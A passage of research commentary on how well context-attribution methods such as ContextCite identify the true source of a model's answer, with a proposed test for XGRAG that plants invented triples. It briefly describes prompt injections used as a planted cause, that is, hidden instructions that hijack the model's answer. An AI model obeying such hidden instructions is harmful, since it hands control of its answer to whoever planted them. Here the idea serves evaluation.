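Cohen-Wang and colleagues had suggested that context attribution would reveal an answer from memory by giving no part of the prompt a high score. In this test, ContextCite's scores did not separate the two kinds of answer. The test had only 35 answers from memory for that model, so the estimate is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval goes no higher than 0.605.

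Abbas and colleagues think this happens because deletion measures how much a passage contributes to the probability of an answer, not where the answer came from. The two can differ when another passage or the model's memory can supply the same number. In ContextCite's defense, it was designed to measure contribution, and Abbas and colleagues agree that none of the methods were designed to identify an answer's origin.

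The best method in the table has a similar weakness. It mostly detects whether the model can produce the number from memory, and a model that can do so may still take the number from the passage. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at numbers that one model could state without any passages, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Across all the models, at most 45% of the answers the method flagged came from memory.

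A fairer way to test attribution is to plant a known cause, so that the test doesn't rely on deleting text to establish the true source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, hidden instructions in a document that take control of the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, an injection that takes over the whole answer is probably easier to find than an ordinary fact.

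The same approach would work for XGRAG. An experimenter could replace (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile) with a triple that names an invented town, and keep only the cases where the model's answer repeats that name. The name could not have come from the model's training data or from another triple, so a reliable method should rank the altered triple at or near the top.
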